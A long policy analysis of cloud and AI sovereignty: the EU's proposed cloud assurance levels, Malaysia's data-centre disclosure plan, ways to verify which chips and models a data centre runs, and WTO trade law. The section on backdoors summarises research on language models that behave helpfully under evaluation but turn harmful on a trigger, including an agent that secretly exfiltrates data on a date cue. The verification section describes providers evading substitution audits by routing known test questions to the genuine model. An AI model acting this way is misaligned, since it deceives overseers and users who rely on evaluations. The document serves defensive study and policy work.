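Level 1 would be the minimum for public bodies that buy cloud services for their own use. At least every two years, each member state would carry out a risk assessment to identify public activities that help preserve "public order". These could be in defence, policing, justice and border control, or in sectors such as energy and health. For each activity, the state would choose level 2, 3 or 4, and the Commission could impose a different level if it found the choice inadequate. Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026) lists tourism marketing, event management and general administration as examples of work outside these activities.

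Level 4, the strictest, would cover very little. A figure of about 1% has circulated, sometimes as the Commission's own estimate, but the articles and recitals contain no percentage. The recitals state only that most public services would not need the highest levels. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*, a news report, credits the figure to the Financial Times and applies it to the public-procurement market rather than to public services.

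A public body could also depart from the rules in exceptional cases, if no recognised service met its needs, a similar tender in the previous year had attracted no suitable bids, or compliance would cost disproportionately more. Private companies would not have to buy graded services, though the Commission could later require risk assessments and protective measures in critical sectors.

### A Chinese model in an American-owned cloud

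Suppose a German ministry wants an assistant that drafts replies to citizens' letters. It chooses an open-weight model from a Chinese laboratory, and an American-owned cloud company runs the model on Nvidia chips in Frankfurt. Germany is the host state, China is the model's home state, and the United States is the supplier state and the home of the operator's parent company.

| Level the ministry needs | American-owned operator | Chinese model | Nvidia chips and CUDA |
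|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Can pass on its own declaration | Not assessed | Chips must be in the EU |
| 2 | Can pass if its safeguards satisfy an auditor | Not assessed | Also: audits of security-relevant code, exit plan |
| 3 | Fails, unless the Commission approves the United States | Not assessed | As level 2 |
| 4 | Fails | Not assessed | CUDA appears to fail |

The model does not affect the result because recital 10 of the proposal counts access to a remotely hosted AI system as a cloud service, but not the AI system itself or its underlying model. A German-owned company with EU staff could therefore run the same Chinese model on the same chips and reach level 3, while the American-owned company would fail at that level even with a French model.

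The levels do restrict what happens to the ministry's data. From level 2 upwards, nobody may use data from the service to train or fine-tune an AI system that a foreign company operates. The ministry's assistant would meet this rule if the Chinese laboratory had only published the weights, because the laboratory would then receive no data. Auditors may request a document giving the model's name, version and training sources, but they would use it to trace the customer's data. If the ministry had instead used the laboratory's own service in China, its letters would have left the EU, and the service would have failed at level 1.

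The levels do not cover the model, so even a German cloud company at level 4 could lose a closed American model if its maker withdrew it. A ministry gets no credit under the levels for avoiding that risk with open weights, and the levels would not protect it against political bias or hidden behaviour in the Chinese model. The EU's AI Act covers models' safety and effects on fundamental rights, but the European Commission acknowledges that the Act does not deal with sovereignty. A ministry that cares about a model's origin would have to write its own condition into the contract.

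Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, could still change the exclusion. They could also make it binding by moving it into an article, since it is now in a recital, which guides interpretation but does not create rules by itself.

### Chips are out, their software is in

The annex excludes hardware too. Auditors would use invoices and asset registers to check that the servers were in the EU, but the country that designed or made the chips would not matter. The Commission deals with risky equipment separately, in its January 2026 proposal on high-risk suppliers.

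The annex covers software, and Nvidia's chips depend on its CUDA software. At levels 2 and 3, the operator would need controls that block harmful remote functions, a plan in case Nvidia failed or Washington imposed restrictions, and audits of the security-relevant source code, which Nvidia would have to open to the auditors. On a literal reading, no service that relies on CUDA could qualify for level 4, even if a European company owned the data centre and the chips, because Nvidia controls how CUDA develops. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, would have the same problem. The Commission may not intend this result, which would leave defence ministries with hardly any AI chips for their most sensitive work, and it could amend the criteria later.

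The origin of chips and models does matter in other parts of the act. In tenders for innovative cloud services and AI systems, public buyers would have to award some points for a bid's contribution to European industry, including its use of European hardware, software and models. The recitals suggest a maximum of 15 points out of 120. A bid with a Chinese model and American chips could lose all 15 and still win if it beat its rival by more than 15 points on the other 105. The Commission could also designate data-centre projects as strategic, which would allow member states to support them. Using chips designed or made in the EU is one of five criteria, and a project needs to meet only two.

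### What "open source first" adds

Despite having "open source first" in its title, Article 41 would only require member states and the EU to encourage public bodies to use open standards and open-source components when they build their cloud and AI systems. Public bodies could still choose proprietary software based on functions, security, total cost and other objective criteria. One recital refers to an obligation to carry out an open-source assessment, but none of the articles creates that obligation.

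Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) nevertheless describes the principle as a structural challenge to companies that sell proprietary software. That seems too strong for the article's current wording, though a government could use the article to justify stricter national rules.

The principle could help the ministry's Chinese model, because Article 41 makes no distinction by country of origin. But it is unclear whether published weights count as an open-source component. The act's definition of "component" comes from an EU product security law that covers software and hardware, and weights are neither program code nor equipment.

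An open-source licence does not guarantee a high assurance level. From level 2 upwards, the operator must prevent anyone from using remote functions in open-source software to disrupt the service. At level 4, it must also show that no foreign company controls the software's development. Many widely used AI tools are open source but depend heavily on engineers at American companies. An operator could argue that the licence lets Europeans continue the project on their own, but the annex does not specify whether that is enough.

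### Too discriminatory or too weak

The European Parliamentary Research Service's briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), updated on 18 November, reports that several EU stakeholders support the proposal, while others, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory and worry about access to the European market.

The charge of discrimination has some basis in the text. At level 3, an American-owned provider could match a European rival in every technical respect and still fail because of its owner. The Commission argues that foreign governments enforce their orders through ownership, so no technical test can replace an ownership rule. It also relies on an exception for public order in world trade rules. The restriction is narrow, since American-owned companies could serve every public body that needs only level 1 and compete at level 2.

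The other critics object to that openness. Open Future, a European think tank, expects the act to preserve the status quo. The European Parliament's co-rapporteurs, the members who lead its work on the act, warn of "sovereignty washing", meaning that foreign-controlled services could gain a European seal of approval without becoming independent. The Commission's own reasoning supports them. It argues in the recitals that the European versions cloud companies already sell do not solve the problem of foreign laws, yet level 2 would accept a foreign-owned service if an auditor was satisfied with its safeguards. The largest American companies already have European subsidiaries and data centres, so many would need to change little to meet level 1.

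How much the act changes depends mainly on how often governments choose level 3, since the text sets no minimum share. If they reserve it for a few police and defence systems, the market will hardly change. If they apply it to hospitals and tax offices, American companies would lose a large group of customers, and European providers might not have enough capacity to serve them. The Commission expects regulated private companies to copy public buyers' requirements over time, which would magnify either result.

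Eurosmart (2026), a trade association for the digital-security industry, strongly backs the proposal's aims but wants a firmer version. Its amendments include regular reviews of the technical criteria, which the draft already requires at least every 18 months, and closer monitoring of which levels public bodies buy. Monitoring purchases would provide evidence on the status-quo criticism by showing whether governments were choosing level 1 or 2 for sensitive work.

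### The state of the legislation in December 2026

The act is a proposal that Parliament and the Council decide on as equals, according to the official summary, the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). The Parliament's research service still listed it as legislation in progress in late November. No operator is certified at any of the four levels, and no public body has to require certification.

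Adoption would not change that immediately, because the act would apply only a year after entering into force. Member states would have the same year to appoint their authorities and complete their first risk assessments. If an assessment required a public body to change provider, the body would then have up to 12 months to move. If the act entered into force in January 2028, for example, the German ministry could keep its assistant in the American-owned cloud until about January 2030, even if Germany decided that the ministry's work needed level 3.

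## Checking what actually runs in the data centre

A host state can enforce a condition on a data centre only if it can find out when someone breaks it. The EU's auditors would read invoices and asset registers, and Chinese officials question a chatbot through an account, but an operator could pass either check and then move the servers or replace the model the following week. A host can learn much more from some of the available signals than from others.

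| Signal | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Customs records | How many chips entered, and who imported them | Where the chips are now |
| Chip serial numbers | Whether a particular chip is in the building | What the chip is computing |
| Electricity use | Whether the site is busy | The number and make of the chips |
| Network traffic | How much data moves, and to which addresses | The content, if the customer encrypts it |
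| Customer identity | Who signed the contract | Who uses the machines behind that name |
| Hash of the weights | Whether a file is an exact copy | Whether that file answers the requests |
| Answers to test questions | Whether a service behaves like the model it claims to run | Rare or well-matched substitutions |
| Proof from the chip | Which software and weights the chip has loaded | What unchecked machines are running |

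### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia is preparing a law that would require data centres to disclose their electricity consumption, the number of graphics processors (GPUs) they import, their locations, their operators and their largest cloud customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, described these requirements on 12 November 2026. He acknowledged that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs legally and then shipped them abroad. Malaysia had approved 117 data-centre projects, of which 55 were operating, and the government wants to monitor them throughout their lives instead of only at approval.

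The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* reports that Johari later said operators need to declare only GPUs covered by American export controls. The register would therefore not show the full mix of chips at a site, so Malaysia could not use it to enforce a domestic-chip requirement, for example. The plan mainly helps to enforce American restrictions, and Johari said Malaysia was prepared to tell American officials which sites hold particular GPUs.

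Malaysia's Digital Ministry expects the bill to reach Parliament in 2027, if the government approves it. The American rule on renting out chips took effect on 19 November and gives data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies until about mid-February to obtain a licence. That deadline will almost certainly pass before the bill becomes law. In late November Malaysia's trade ministry had no details of operators' China-based customers and was still asking Washington to clarify the rule. Malaysia introduced controls on the export, transit and transshipment of powerful American AI chips in July 2025, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). But those controls deal with chips that leave the country, and a chip that a customer in China rents over the internet stays in Malaysia.

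Neighbouring Singapore passed its own data-centre law on 7 October 2026. Sites of at least 10 megawatts will have to plan for security failures and disasters and report incidents, and those of at least 3 megawatts will have to meet energy-efficiency standards, according to *Singapore tables Digital Infrastructure Bill following industry feedback, pledges to streamline implementation* (The Business Times). The regulator can fine companies up to S$1 million or 10% of their Singapore turnover, according to *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules* (The Straits Times). The duties described in these reports concern reliability and energy, so an operator could meet them all without telling the regulator which chips or models it runs.

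### Why a power meter cannot count chips

Malaysia hopes to spot smuggling by comparing GPU imports with electricity use. Tom's Hardware objects that the comparison is too imprecise. Nvidia rates its H100 and H200 chips at 700 watts and its B200 at 1,000 watts, but a chip often draws less than its rating. The servers' processors, memory and network equipment also use power, as does the cooling.

Let *P* be the site's power draw, *w* the rated power of one chip and *u* the fraction of that rating the chip actually draws. Let *s* be the power of the whole server divided by the power of its accelerators. Engineers call the site's total power divided by the power of its computing equipment its power usage effectiveness, or PUE. The number of chips is then

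*N* = *P* / (*w* × *u* × *s* × PUE).

Suppose the meter reads 50 megawatts. The table uses illustrative ranges of 0.6 to 1 for *u*, 1.3 to 1.8 for *s*, and 1.1 to 1.5 for PUE. Low overhead means the smallest values of *s* and PUE, which multiply the chip's power by 1.43, and high overhead means the largest values, which multiply it by 2.7.

| Chip | Average draw | Overhead | Site power per chip | Chips implied by 50 MW |
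|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 420 W | Low | 601 W | 83,000 |
| H100 | 700 W | Low | 1,001 W | 50,000 |
| H100 | 700 W | High | 1,890 W | 26,000 |
| B200 | 1,000 W | High | 2,700 W | 19,000 |

The same power reading could come from anywhere between 19,000 and 83,000 chips. A tenant that declared 30,000 H100s and secretly shipped 10,000 abroad could even draw more power than one that kept them all. The remaining 20,000, running at full power with high overhead, would draw about 38 megawatts, while all 30,000 with low overhead would draw 30.

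Better records would help only partly. Inspectors who knew the chip type, server design and PUE would still have to guess how heavily the chips were being used, because 20,000 chips at full power use as much electricity as 30,000 at two-thirds. Undeclared chips outside the American controls would also add to the site's electricity use.

A very low power reading is more informative. Under the same assumptions, 30,000 working H100s need at least 18 megawatts, so a site that draws 3 megawatts is not running them. The explanation may still be innocent, because chips can wait a long time to be installed. The Malaysian plan would also charge operators for all the power capacity they reserve, used or not, which would make it more expensive to keep an empty hall as cover for re-exports.

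Physical checks would be more direct. If 10% of the declared chips are missing, an inspector who picks 30 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips has a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1% are missing, the inspector needs about 300 checks for a 95% chance. Johari did not specify whether the law would require serial numbers or allow inspections.

### Traffic and customer records

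Network traffic can show that a site serves users in a particular country, unless they connect through a relay somewhere else. It reveals little about what they are doing, because most customers encrypt their connections. It also would not reliably show that a model had been copied out, because a 70-gigabyte file of weights crosses a 10-gigabit-per-second link in about a minute and looks like any other large download.

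Operators can see more than the state can. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) judged in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud providers could probably tell large-scale training from inference, and estimate how much computing a job used, without reading the customer's code or data. Providers would mostly use data they already collect, such as billing records and basic measurements of how customers use the hardware. This would let a host check a condition such as "no training runs above a certain size".

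They also considered it feasible to verify the identity of large customers if the process is rigorous enough. But a contract may name a local subsidiary or a reseller, so a rule that depends on where the customer is headquartered also requires ownership records.

### Comparing the weights file with the original

If an operator stores a model's weights on its own disks, the host can check the file directly. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single number in the file gives a different one. If the model's maker publishes the hash of the original, an inspector can confirm within minutes that the copy in the data centre is identical.

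A hash mismatch proves very little. Operators often compress a model by storing its weights at lower precision, which makes it cheaper to run, and this changes the hash just as swapping in a different model would. Fine-tuning to meet national conduct rules also changes it. To judge how far two models differ, inspectors need to compare the weights themselves, as critics did in Naver's case.

Even a perfect match shows only that the approved file is on the disk. The operator could keep it there and use a different model to answer the public.

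### Testing a service from the outside

An auditor can question the running service and compare its answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. AI models choose their words partly at random, so two unmodified copies rarely give identical answers to the same question, and the comparison has to be statistical.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) designed a method that many later tests build on. In simulations, they gave both the service and the reference weights 25 prompts, drew an average of 10 answers per prompt, and cut the answers off at 50 tokens (words or word fragments). They then counted the positions at which two answers had the same token.

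Suppose two answers from the reference model agree at 12 positions on average, as do two answers from the service, but an answer from the reference model and one from the service agree at only 9. The distance between the models is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. For two copies of the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the distance close to 0. To see whether 6 is larger than chance would produce, a computer repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two groups and recalculates the distance.

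With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the test detected compressed and watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%, and light fine-tuning on about a thousand examples more than half the time. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's open-weight Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar each. Eleven gave measurably different answers from Meta's published weights. Some differed from the original more than a completely different model would have. The test cannot distinguish deliberate substitution from a software error.

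Providers can also evade such tests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, simulated a provider that sent only some requests to a compressed model. When the share was 20%, the method of Gao and colleagues detected the switch no more often than it would raise a false alarm. If officials reuse a published question bank, a provider can also recognise the questions and send only those to the genuine model. Asking the model for its name is even less reliable, because the provider can instruct it to give a different one.

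Newer tests look for individual answers that do not fit the claimed model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) proposes scoring each answer by how surprising it would be if the claimed model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which shift all the scores together, so the test first corrects for that shift. It then counts the answers that remain very surprising and raises an alarm if there are more than an honest provider's settings would produce.

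Across 26 honest services running two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemma-4-31B-it, the test raised false alarms in no more than 6.9% of audits of any one service. In 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and answer length, 200 requests costing under 16 cents gave the test at least a 69% chance of catching a provider that replaced a tenth of its answers. The test performed worst when the substitute was the previous version of the same Qwen model. When that version ran on the developer's own platform and wrote long answers, the test caught it at most 7% of the time, even if it supplied a quarter of the answers.

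A host can repeat a cheap test every month. If each audit has a 33% chance of detection, the rate for the same older Qwen model with short answers, 12 independent audits would catch a dishonest provider more than 99% of the time. But with a 3.5% false-alarm rate, an honest provider would have about a one-in-three chance of triggering at least one alarm over the year. An alarm is therefore better grounds for an inspection than for a fine.

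Conduct rules could also cause false alarms. In the *API-TAIL* experiments, a service that openly added its own standing instructions to Qwen set off the alarm in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones. If a government required operators to add instructions about forbidden topics, every compliant service could look like a substitute model unless the auditor added the same instructions to the reference copy. *AgentProv* (2026) compares models by the software tools they choose in set situations, rather than by their text, and distinguished all 630 pairs tested.

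All this assumes that the auditor has a trusted reference. Anyone can download one for an open-weight model, but for a closed model the auditor must buy answers from the maker. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, did this to check resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini in places the makers do not serve. Of 24 model endpoints at three of these resellers, 11 failed a fingerprint test of the model's identity. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a failed fingerprint test is evidence of substitution but not proof, and that a pass does not show which model will be running the following month. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that weaker models can also learn to imitate a stronger model's fingerprint.

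A host state has an advantage over an ordinary customer because it can order the operator to cooperate. *DiFR* (2025) relies on a shared seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices. An auditor who knows the seed can run the same request on a trusted copy of the model and check whether the copy would have chosen the same words, apart from small differences between machines. This check is much harder to fool than a comparison of averages, but the operator has to record the seeds.

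### Proof from the chip

The hardware can provide the strongest evidence of which model is running. Nvidia's recent chips, including the H100 and B200, offer a trusted execution environment, a sealed area where even the operator's staff cannot read or alter what runs there. When the operator loads a model into it, the hardware calculates hashes of the software and the weights and signs them with a secret key built into the chip. An inspector, or the user's device, checks with the chip maker that the signature is genuine and compares the hashes with those of the approved model.

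Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown by running an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a single H100. With 64 simultaneous requests, the sealed system produced 943 tokens a second, against 971 without protection, a loss of under 3%. With one request at a time, the loss was 15%. The loss for a busy commercial service would probably be closer to 3%, though a large model spread over dozens of chips might behave differently.

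The proof covers only the chips that produce it. An operator could show inspectors a sealed machine and serve the public from others, so a host state would have to require a proof with every connection. It would also have to require software that outsiders can examine, because nobody can tell what an unknown program does from its hash.

Cai and colleagues also point out that the method requires trust in the chip maker instead of the operator. The sealed area keeps out the host's inspectors too, so a government that relies on the method gives up the ability to read the customer's data on the machine.

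### Behaviour that inspection misses

Even if a host has confirmed, by hash or by chip, that its data centre runs exactly the model it approved, the model may contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase or a date. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that tampering with a model or its training can produce behaviour that looks normal in most cases but changes under specific conditions.

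Ordinary testing is unlikely to find the trigger. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible two-token phrases, and a tester who tried a million a day would need almost seven years. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to behave helpfully during evaluation and turn harmful when given a cue such as the current year. In *SilentCall* (2026), researchers built a similar trigger into an AI agent, a model that can use software tools. The agent secretly sent data out when its instructions contained a date in 2026, so a test using a date from another year would probably have missed it.

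Automated scanners do better than guessing triggers. Microsoft's looks for traces of the trigger that the model memorised during training. It found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Those backdoors always produced a fixed output. When the backdoor instead made models write insecure code, which varies more, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading open-weight models, and the method offers no formal guarantee. Other methods may find only phrases close to the trigger. One search in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found such phrases, but none set off the hidden behaviour.

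Inspectors can also look for backdoor triggers without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracted the weights of a trusted base model from those of a suspect fine-tuned version and measured which tokens the changes affected most, compared with a few clean fine-tunes. In 14 of 14 ordinary cases on two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger. However, an attacker who knew the method could defeat it without weakening the backdoor. Earlier methods, which use weights only to classify models as clean or backdoored, became less accurate as models grew. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, one fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

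For a host state, the need for a trusted base model is the bigger obstacle. Malaysia could use Khilar's method to check whether a local company had hidden something in its own version of Qwen, but not to check Qwen itself, because any backdoor the original developer had planted would be in both files and subtracting one from the other would remove it.

Access to a model's weights does not guarantee that an inspector can find a backdoor. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that the trainer of certain networks can plant a backdoor that leaves the weights almost indistinguishable from honestly trained ones, even to an inspector with every weight and unlimited computing power. The trainer can then change any input drastically while barely changing the output, which could hide something from an automated detector. The proof applies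 to networks whose first layer consists of fixed random numbers and whose later layers meet certain mathematical limits. Today's chatbots are built differently, so the result does not show that backdoors in chatbots would be undetectable.

Researchers ran the experiments above on models that they or others had deliberately poisoned, so the results show how well detection works but not how common backdoors are in the models companies publish.

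### Cloud companies as enforcers

Since operators see more of what runs in their data centres than governments do, Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud companies help enforce AI rules, much as banks check their customers for money laundering. The companies would secure their systems, keep records, verify what customers report, and cut off customers who break the rules. The proposal focuses on the most powerful AI systems and on customers who use very large amounts of computing power.

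They rated record keeping and closing a customer's account as highly feasible. In 2024, a cloud company could not block a particular model or check what data a customer trained on without looking at the customer's code or data. A host could therefore ask a cloud company to report every customer that rents more than a thousand accelerators, but not to keep a banned model off its rented machines without such inspection. Proof from the chip might solve this by letting customers show which model they run while keeping everything else private. A cloud company that sells access to the model itself already knows which one it is serving.

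Many data centres, however, offer colocation rather than cloud services, meaning the landlord supplies the building, power and cooling, and tenants bring their own servers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Star that these landlords may have little idea who ultimately uses the computing power. Confidentiality agreements also bind most Malaysian operators. Tan suggested a secure reporting channel so that the authorities could identify affected sites without exposing commercial secrets.

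The objection is strong against any rule that makes the landlord answer for a tenant's AI models, but weaker against one that divides the duties between them. The landlord knows who rents each room and how much power it draws, and can let inspectors in to count the chips. The tenant controls the servers, so it can report its own customers and provide the hash or the chip's proof for any model it runs itself. Malaysia's plan asks for information on both operators and large customers, but the published descriptions do not make clear who would have to report a tenant's customers.

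Using companies as inspectors has other weaknesses. Some of the largest cloud companies also develop AI, so they would be checking themselves or their close partners. A customer could split a large job between several providers to stay under each one's reporting threshold. An American operator that collected customer records for Malaysia might also have to hand them to American authorities.

Heim and colleagues expect some customers to move to countries with looser rules unless many governments adopt the same scheme. They also warn that stricter oversight could make foreign buyers, including governments, less willing to use American cloud companies.

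## What trade law allows

Even if a host government can enforce a condition, it may have promised other states not to impose it. Most of these promises are in World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements. The WTO's 166 members include China, the United States, South Korea, Malaysia and all the EU countries. Newer trade agreements add rules about software and server location.

### Equal treatment and the purchasing exception

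The WTO's basic rule for goods sold inside a country is national treatment. Under Article III:4 of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a government must treat imported products at least as well as similar domestic ones in its rules on sale, purchase and use. A law requiring data centres to install domestic accelerators would break this rule unless an exception applied.

The WTO's *Agreement on Trade-Related Investment Measures* applies national treatment to conditions on investors. Under its annex, a government breaches this rule if it requires a company to buy or use domestic products, whether it defines them by type, volume, value or share of local production. The ban covers both direct orders and conditions for obtaining an advantage, so a government cannot avoid it by offering tax relief only to companies that meet a quota for domestic chips. WTO subsidy rules separately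 prohibit subsidies that depend on using domestic goods instead of imports.

Governments have more freedom to support manufacturers. GATT lets them subsidise domestic producers directly, although other WTO members can respond if the subsidies harm their own industries. South Korea therefore probably reduced its legal risk when it replaced its chip quota with funding for Korean chipmakers.

Article III:8(a) of GATT exempts government purchases from national treatment. The exemption applies only when a governmental agency buys products for governmental purposes, and not to resell them commercially or use them to make goods for commercial sale.

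### Ontario's electricity and India's solar cells

The Canadian province of Ontario paid guaranteed prices for renewable electricity, but only to generators that used enough local equipment. The required share was 60%, according to pv magazine's *WTO confirms Ontario's FIT's breach rules*. Japan and the EU complained to the WTO, and Canada replied that Ontario was buying the electricity, so the exception for government purchasing applied.

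The Appellate Body, which heard appeals in WTO disputes, rejected that defence in May 2013. According to the WTO's *Canada*, a one-page summary of the case, it did so because the exception applies only if the foreign product facing discrimination competes with the product the government buys. Ontario bought electricity but discriminated against foreign generating equipment, which does not compete with electricity. The local-content rule therefore broke both national treatment and the investment agreement. The Appellate Body lacked the facts to decide whether the guaranteed prices were also an illegal subsidy.

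India bought solar power from developers who had to use Indian cells and modules, and the United States complained. India invoked the exception for government procurement, arguing that cells were so fundamental to solar power that a government buying the power was in effect buying the cells. The WTO's Appellate Body rejected this argument in 2016. It held that the exception applies only if the product the government buys competes with the product it discriminates against. It left open whether the exception could ever cover discrimination over inputs, but that question arises only once this test is met.

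According to Third World Network, which follows trade policy for developing countries, India objected that a state would now have to buy the solar cells, not just the electricity they generate, to have any chance of using the exception.

### From electricity to computing power

No WTO panel has ruled on a domestic-chip requirement, so applying these cases to data centres is an inference. A ministry that rents computing power from a private data centre and insists on domestic chips is buying computing power but discriminating against foreign accelerators, much as India bought electricity but discriminated against foreign solar cells. If computing power and accelerators do not compete with each other, the purchasing exception does not apply and the requirement breaches national treatment.

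The ministry has a better argument than India had. A customer who needs an H100 can buy one or rent one by the hour, so rented computing power is a closer substitute for a chip than electricity is for a solar cell. But the Appellate Body also held in India's case that the exception covers only purchases, and renting a chip is not buying it. Computing power is also a service, which a separate WTO agreement covers. That agreement's purchasing exception would let the ministry favour a domestic cloud company, but it does not change the rules on goods such as chips. The same reasoning could apply to the EU's plan to award points for European hardware when public bodies buy cloud services.

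If the ministry buys the chips itself, it passes the competition test, because Korean or Chinese accelerators compete directly with Nvidia's, but it still has to meet the other conditions. The panel that first heard India's case thought it far from obvious that a government would meet them even by buying the cells directly. A ministry that buys chips to run its own chatbot probably would meet them. A national computing centre that rents computing power to companies, as South Korea planned, is harder to defend, because a company with a 51% state share may not be a governmental agency and renting to start-ups may not be a governmental purpose. A defender could answer that the exception rules out making goods for commercial sale, whereas the centre would sell a service.

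The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chipmakers, told American trade officials that China's domestic-chip requirements are inconsistent with WTO rules, and that the WTO exception for government purchasing does not cover state-owned enterprises engaged in commercial activity. On that view, China Mobile and China Telecom could not rely on the exception when they equip the planned national computing network. Its members lose sales because of China's requirements. The association did not discuss governments that buy computing services.

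A government that only funds a data centre has an even weaker claim to the exception, because a grant is not a purchase. The closest precedent is a case China won on 30 January 2026, when a WTO panel ruled against American clean-energy tax credits that paid a bonus for using American-made equipment. The panel found that the credits breached national treatment and were prohibited subsidies, according to the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), which rejects the ruling. China's reported guidance for state-funded data centres and its provinces' cheap electricity for users of domestic chips also reward the use of domestic equipment.

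| What the government does | Closest precedent | Does the purchasing exception help? |
|---|---|---|
| Orders private operators to use domestic chips | Annex to the investment agreement | No, it buys nothing |
| Offers grants or cheap power for using them | American tax credits, 2026 | No, a grant is not a purchase |
| Rents computing power and insists on domestic chips | Ontario and India | Probably not |
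| Buys domestic chips for its ministries' own work | None | Probably |
| Buys domestic chips and rents out the computing power | None | Doubtful |

The exception gives less freedom to governments that have joined the WTO's separate Agreement on Government Procurement. Its members, including the United States, the EU, Japan and South Korea, have promised each other equal treatment in many public contracts. China and Malaysia are not members.

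### Shortage and security as defences

India also relied on a GATT exception for measures essential to acquiring products in short supply. The panel counted supply from all sources, so a country that made few solar cells but could import plenty was not short of them. It doubted that a risk of shortage was enough, and held that the risk would at least have to be imminent. The Appellate Body upheld the result. China might be able to show a shortage of accelerators, because American controls limit imports and Chinese factories are at capacity. But a rule excluding foreign chips makes the shortage worse, so Beijing would struggle to show that the rule was essential to acquiring chips.

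The GATT's security exception, Article XXI, lets a state take action that it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including when trade supplies armed forces and during war or another emergency in international relations. Since 2019, WTO panels have held that they may check whether those circumstances exist. The United States maintains that each state judges this for itself.

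China could use Article XXI to defend its chip rules, and the United States could use it to defend its export controls. China complained to the WTO about the American chip controls in December 2022 and has revised the complaint three times, but the dispute has not reached a panel. In *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, Jaffe (2026) finds it a surprisingly close call whether the controls break GATT's ordinary rules and whether Article XXI would excuse them. Similar questions go back to Czechoslovakia's 1949 complaint against the United States, and Jaffe argues that governments and adjudicators have deliberately left the answers vague.

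A narrow reading of the exception would help China challenge Washington's controls but would make its own domestic-chip requirements harder to defend. A broad reading would protect both countries' measures.

### Source code, weights and local servers

The older WTO agreements were written before cloud computing, but newer trade agreements limit the conditions governments can place on software and servers. The CPTPP, whose members include Japan, Canada, Vietnam, Malaysia and the United Kingdom, bars governments from demanding the source code of mass-market software as a condition for selling it. It also bars them from requiring companies to use local servers as a condition of doing business, unless the requirement serves a legitimate public policy and goes no further than necessary. The 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada extends the source-code rule to algorithms expressed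 in that code, and its ban on local-server requirements has no general public-policy exception.

A ban on local-server requirements affects whether a country becomes a host state, because a government bound by one cannot easily force a foreign chatbot company to serve its citizens from a domestic data centre. But both agreements exempt government procurement from the ban, so a ministry can still require its own chatbot to run locally.

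Clauses on source code and algorithms fit model weights poorly. Programmers write source code, and an algorithm is a defined series of steps, whereas training produces weights. A government could plausibly argue that these clauses do not cover a duty to hand over weights. A company could reply that weights serve the same function as an algorithm in ordinary software, but that reading stretches the wording.

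The United States and Malaysia signed the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (The White House, 2025) on 26 October 2025. Article 3.4 would bar Malaysia from requiring American companies to transfer or give access to "a particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business. A closed model's weights probably count as proprietary knowledge. Published weights would hardly need the protection, since a regulator can download them.

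The exceptions are narrower than the ban. A regulator or court may require a company to provide source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, for a specific investigation, inspection or legal proceeding, with safeguards against disclosure. Malaysia may also require access to software that critical infrastructure needs to function, and changes to source code that make software comply with the law. None of these exceptions mentions weights, so on a literal reading Malaysian inspectors could demand a closed model's code but not its weights. The inspectors could reply that the ban does not apply, because a request in a particular investigation is not a condition of doing business. A rule that every developer deposit its weights before launch would be much harder to defend. Inspectors could avoid most of the problem by checking a hash or questioning the model through an account, because neither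 requires the company to hand over the weights.

### What Malaysia promised

Article 3.4 would also stop Malaysia from making American companies buy, use or favour a particular technology. Malaysia could hardly require an American cloud company to install domestic chips or offer a national model. The article exempts government procurement, so a Malaysian ministry could still ask for a Malaysian model in its own contracts. Because the article protects only American companies, Malaysia would be freer to require a Singaporean operator to offer a national model.

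Malaysia could not easily avoid trade rules by using state-owned companies. It would have to ensure that they buy and sell on commercial grounds and do not discriminate against American goods or services. A state-owned data-centre company that rejected Nvidia chips to help a local supplier would probably break that commitment, even if the purchase did qualify for GATT's exception.

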